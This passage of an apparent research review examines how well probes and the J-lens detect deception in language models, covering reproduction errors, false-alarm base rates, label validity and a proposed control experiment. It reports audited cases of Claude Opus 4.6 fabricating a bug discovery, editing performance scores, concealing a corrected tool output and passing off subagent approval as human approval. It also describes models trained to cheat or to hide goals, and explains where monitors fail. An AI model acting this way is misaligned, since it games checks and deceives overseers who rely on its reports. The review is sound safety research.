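p(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

high for the deceptive responses and low for the honest ones. The score of a new response is the average over its tokens. Researchers usually choose the alarm threshold so that only 1 percent of ordinary, harmless responses exceed it.

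Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known probe of this kind in 2025. Their training data placed the same true statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They tested the probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to deceive someone, and reported that it caught at least 96 percent of the deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

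In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the harmless responses, instead of each response's average score. When they set the threshold as the original paper describes, detection fell to 73.2 percent.

A probe trained on opposing instructions may also learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the two labels agree:

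agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where *d* is how often the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 2 percent of the time when told to be honest and 90 percent when told to deceive, the labels agree 94 percent of the time. A probe that detected only the instruction would then appear to be a lie detector with 94 percent accuracy.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the Goldowsky-Dill probes on false statements that were not deceptive, made when the model was being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only", speaking as a medieval peasant, or translating someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these statements as deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a baseline probe also flagged harmless fiction, and even a truthful answer by a model acting as a Boeing spokesperson, whose instructions allowed it to play down bad news.

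### Different lies, different signals

Probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies told by open models, was built to test this. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) applied several probes to four of the Liars' Bench datasets. The table compares the AUROC of an ordinary logistic probe, placed two thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with that of a probe trained on half of the dataset it was tested on.

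| Lie | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be human or an AI, as instructed | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the ordinary probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. The high values in the last column show that the activations separate lies from honest answers within each dataset, though incidental differences between the two could explain part of this. The probe in that column also had the advantage of a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?"

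Lies that come from training are harder to detect than lies that a prompt requests. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One reasoned that its user was a woman, chose feminine endings in a French translation, and then denied knowing the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill method had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. A language model that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

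Spontaneous lies, which a model tells without being instructed to, may be even harder to detect. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9 percent of spontaneous lies in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2 percent in a 70-billion-parameter one. According to the study, it missed the rest because they were subtle.

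von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of the properties that probes mistake for honesty. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, apparently because they associated honesty with following instructions. A new linear probe, trained partly on questions where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, scored perfectly on this test and on two others. It also reached 0.976 when the researchers inserted both true and false answers after a prompt to play someone like a flat-earther.

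More varied training data and larger probes help too. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and trained probes that read six layers and many tokens at once. In simulated sabotage tasks, their probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the model's actions.

The same study tests whether a probe can detect lies that can't be identified from the text alone. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free-tier users. A probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials to business customers at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. When the model made the same denials to free-tier users, the probe flagged only 2 percent. Results for seven other hidden goals were more mixed, with AUROCs as low as 0.63. Across all eight goals, the probability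 the model assigned to admitting a lie when asked detected lies about as well as the probe.

### One lie in a thousand answers

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if lies are rare. If a share π of answers are lies, the probe catches a share *d* of them, and it flags a share *f* of honest answers, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If 1 in 1,000 answers is a lie, 100,000 answers include 100 lies and 99,900 honest answers. A probe that detects 95 percent of lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers would catch 95 lies and flag 999 honest answers. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged answers, or about 9 percent, would be lies. For half the flagged answers to be lies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

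Ambiguous inputs could make this worse. Suppose 5 percent of the honest answers concern ambiguous inputs, and the probe flags 20 percent of those because the rejected reading is still active. False alarms then rise from 999 to 1,948, and the share of alarms that are real falls to 4.7 percent. The 20 percent figure is invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real rate.

Adding a second detector helps only if it fails on different inputs from the first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only about 10 of the original 999 false alarms would be flagged by both detectors, and 90 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. But if both detectors react to the same rejected readings, all 999 false alarms on ambiguous inputs remain, and only 8 percent of the alarms are real.

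Assuming that a probe will catch 95 percent of lies at a low false-alarm rate is also optimistic. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on transcripts of agents that falsified their work. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9 percent of the falsified runs when the threshold allowed 1 percent false alarms on neutral turns, and 56.8 percent at 2 percent. The probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts written by Gemini, so it could not measure what Gemini itself represented as true.

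### Whether the labelled lies are lies

All these detection rates depend on correct labels, and Smith and colleagues argue that convincing examples of strategic deception are scarce. They give three reasons. A deceptive act may be a trained reflex, more like an opossum playing dead than a poker player bluffing. A model in a fictional scenario may only be playing a deceptive character. And a prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed what it believes.

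The last problem is related to competing readings, because a model may read an ambiguous question differently under a different prompt. Liars' Bench labels some wrong answers as lies if the model had answered the same question correctly under harmless prompts. Cooney and colleagues had a model with no safety refusals check the underlying questions, and it classified 8 percent of them as ambiguous or having more than one correct answer. When it checked the samples themselves, it disagreed with the official answer in 34 percent of those labelled as lies, compared with 13 percent of those labelled honest. The checker makes mistakes too, but some of these "lies" may be answers to a different reading of the question.

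Hollinsworth and colleagues target knowing falsehoods, which is a partial reply because it does not require establishing intent. Smith and colleagues had already considered this approach and expected it to help, but not to remove the difficulty of establishing belief. Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity. Researchers need some way to find out what a model believes to prove that it is lying, so every test set consists of lies that at least one method can detect. They also reply, more practically, that a detector can be useful to auditors even if it responds to misbehaviour in general.

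To distinguish a lie from a rejected reading, a monitor has to detect what the model believes, but not why it answered as it did. Statements the model believes are false are therefore a good target for detection when the input is clear. But if the model assigns 55 percent probability to one reading and 45 percent to the other, neither answer contradicts a settled belief, so neither is a lie, though it would be misleading for the model to sound certain.

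### "Panic" and "fake" in Claude Opus 4.6

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens in audits of Claude Opus 4.6. The J-lens shows words that a model's activations dispose it to say. In one coding session, the model had to find a bug in an operating-system kernel. When it failed, it decided to insert a fake bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed course. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word that suggested deception, and stayed prominent while the model wavered between going through with the fabrication and making one more honest attempt.

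This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a model that switches back and forth. However, the model wavered in text it was writing, so each new sentence changed its input. It was also choosing between two plans, not two readings of the same evidence. The lens reading did not alternate, since "fake" was prominent whichever plan the model was leaning towards in its text. The word may have reflected that the model was considering the fabricated bug as a topic, rather than that it had decided to use it.

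A better test would separately track words for the honest plan, such as "genuine", and check whether their strength rose and fell with the text. Researchers could also stop the model at each turning point and generate many continuations. If the activations just before a reversal predicted which plan came next, that would be evidence that the text followed an internal change.

In three other audits, the model hid something or cheated:

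| What the model did | Words in the lens |
|---|---|
| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without saying so | "hiding", "secret" |
| Had a subagent approve its action, then passed this off as human approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

The replaced tool output shows how concealment differs from a false statement. The value was correct, so a probe for knowing falsehoods might have nothing to detect. The word "hiding" also appeared before the wrong output arrived, probably because the system prompt described tool calls as private. A monitor triggered by that word would have raised an alarm before there was anything to conceal.

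The word "fake" doesn't indicate who is being deceptive. It also appeared when Opus 4.5 read the planted search results, and a careful model should recognise a fake. These are selected case studies, and Gurnee and colleagues don't report how often such words appear in honest coding sessions, so they give no false-alarm rate.

### Two models trained to misbehave

Two experiments with deliberately misaligned models do include a baseline. Researchers had given the first model synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments where it learned to cheat. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function that checks credit-card numbers, made its reply begin with "I", and applied the lens at that word. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were prominent, but they were almost absent in a version of the model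 that had received neither the documents nor the coding training. Later safety training weakened the signal without removing it.

The words were prominent after training on the synthetic documents alone, before the model had practised cheating in the coding environments. The signal may therefore reflect what the model had learned about cheating as well as any disposition to cheat. It also appeared on requests that gave the model nothing to lie about, so it can't be used to identify a particular answer as a lie.

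The second model had learned to please reward models, the systems that score responses during training, by exploiting biases it believed they had, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. It concealed this goal from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared in a baseline model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens found neither word in the trained model.

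An unreported concept can also reflect a standing trait of the model, such as a hidden goal. A model that answers a multiplication question correctly while representing that goal isn't lying about the multiplication and hasn't rejected another reading of the question. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to screen for such traits, but caution that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space entirely. In both experiments, they had a clean version of the model and knew which words to look for. Auditors of a new model may lack these advantages.

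### A control that nobody seems to have run

To find out whether a deception probe reacts to rejected readings, researchers could cross two factors, with ambiguous and clear inputs under honest and deceptive instructions. The duck-rabbit is a poor choice because "duck" and "rabbit" are both correct. A garden-path sentence works better because its ending settles the meaning while the rejected parse can remain active. The question could be whether the sentence says that the boy fed the chicken:

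| Sentence | Told to be honest | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: "The boy who was fed the chicken smiled" | "No" | "Yes", a lie |
| Ambiguous at first: "The boy fed the chicken smiled" | "No", with the other parse possibly still active | "Yes", a lie |

Let *s* be the average probe score in each cell, with C and A for clear and ambiguous sentences and H and D for honest and deceptive answers. The two effects are

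deception effect = ½[(s_CD − s_CH) + (s_AD − s_AH)]

ambiguity effect = ½[(s_AH − s_CH) + (s_AD − s_CD)].

A good probe would have a large deception effect and an ambiguity effect near zero. The false-alarm rates in the two honest cells also matter, because a small difference in average scores can mean that many more answers cross the threshold.

Models often misread garden-path sentences, so the researchers should first check that the model correctly answers "no" under a neutral prompt. Otherwise, a "yes" may be a mistake rather than a lie. They should label each trial by what the model did instead of by its instruction, and include trials where it didn't follow the instruction. Half of the questions should have "yes" as the true answer, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the word. A separate probe should confirm that the rejected parse is still active in the honest answers. If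 it isn't, a low false-alarm rate is weak evidence that the deception probe can tell a rejected reading from a lie.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. Von Klinski and colleagues come close with a test in which examples in the prompt make a false answer more probable than the true one. The original Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.40 on this test, which suggests that it partly tracked which answer was more probable. But the examples rewarded wrong answers, so the false answer didn't come from a second reading of the question. Gupta and colleagues propose controls that use false statements made without deception. Testing for a rejected reading would instead require true statements made while a false alternative is still active.

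The hidden-goal tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues have some of that structure. When an honest model denies a goal that the question describes, it must represent the goal to reject it, and the probes usually distinguished such denials from lies. This is encouraging, but the model had no evidence for the goal it denied. A garden-path sentence does temporarily support the wrong parse, so that parse may leave a stronger trace.

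If a probe failed the crossed test, researchers could also train it on honest answers to ambiguous inputs. They would then have to test it on a different kind of ambiguity, such as ambiguous pictures or scenarios that might be tests, to make sure it hadn't merely learned to ignore garden-path sentences.
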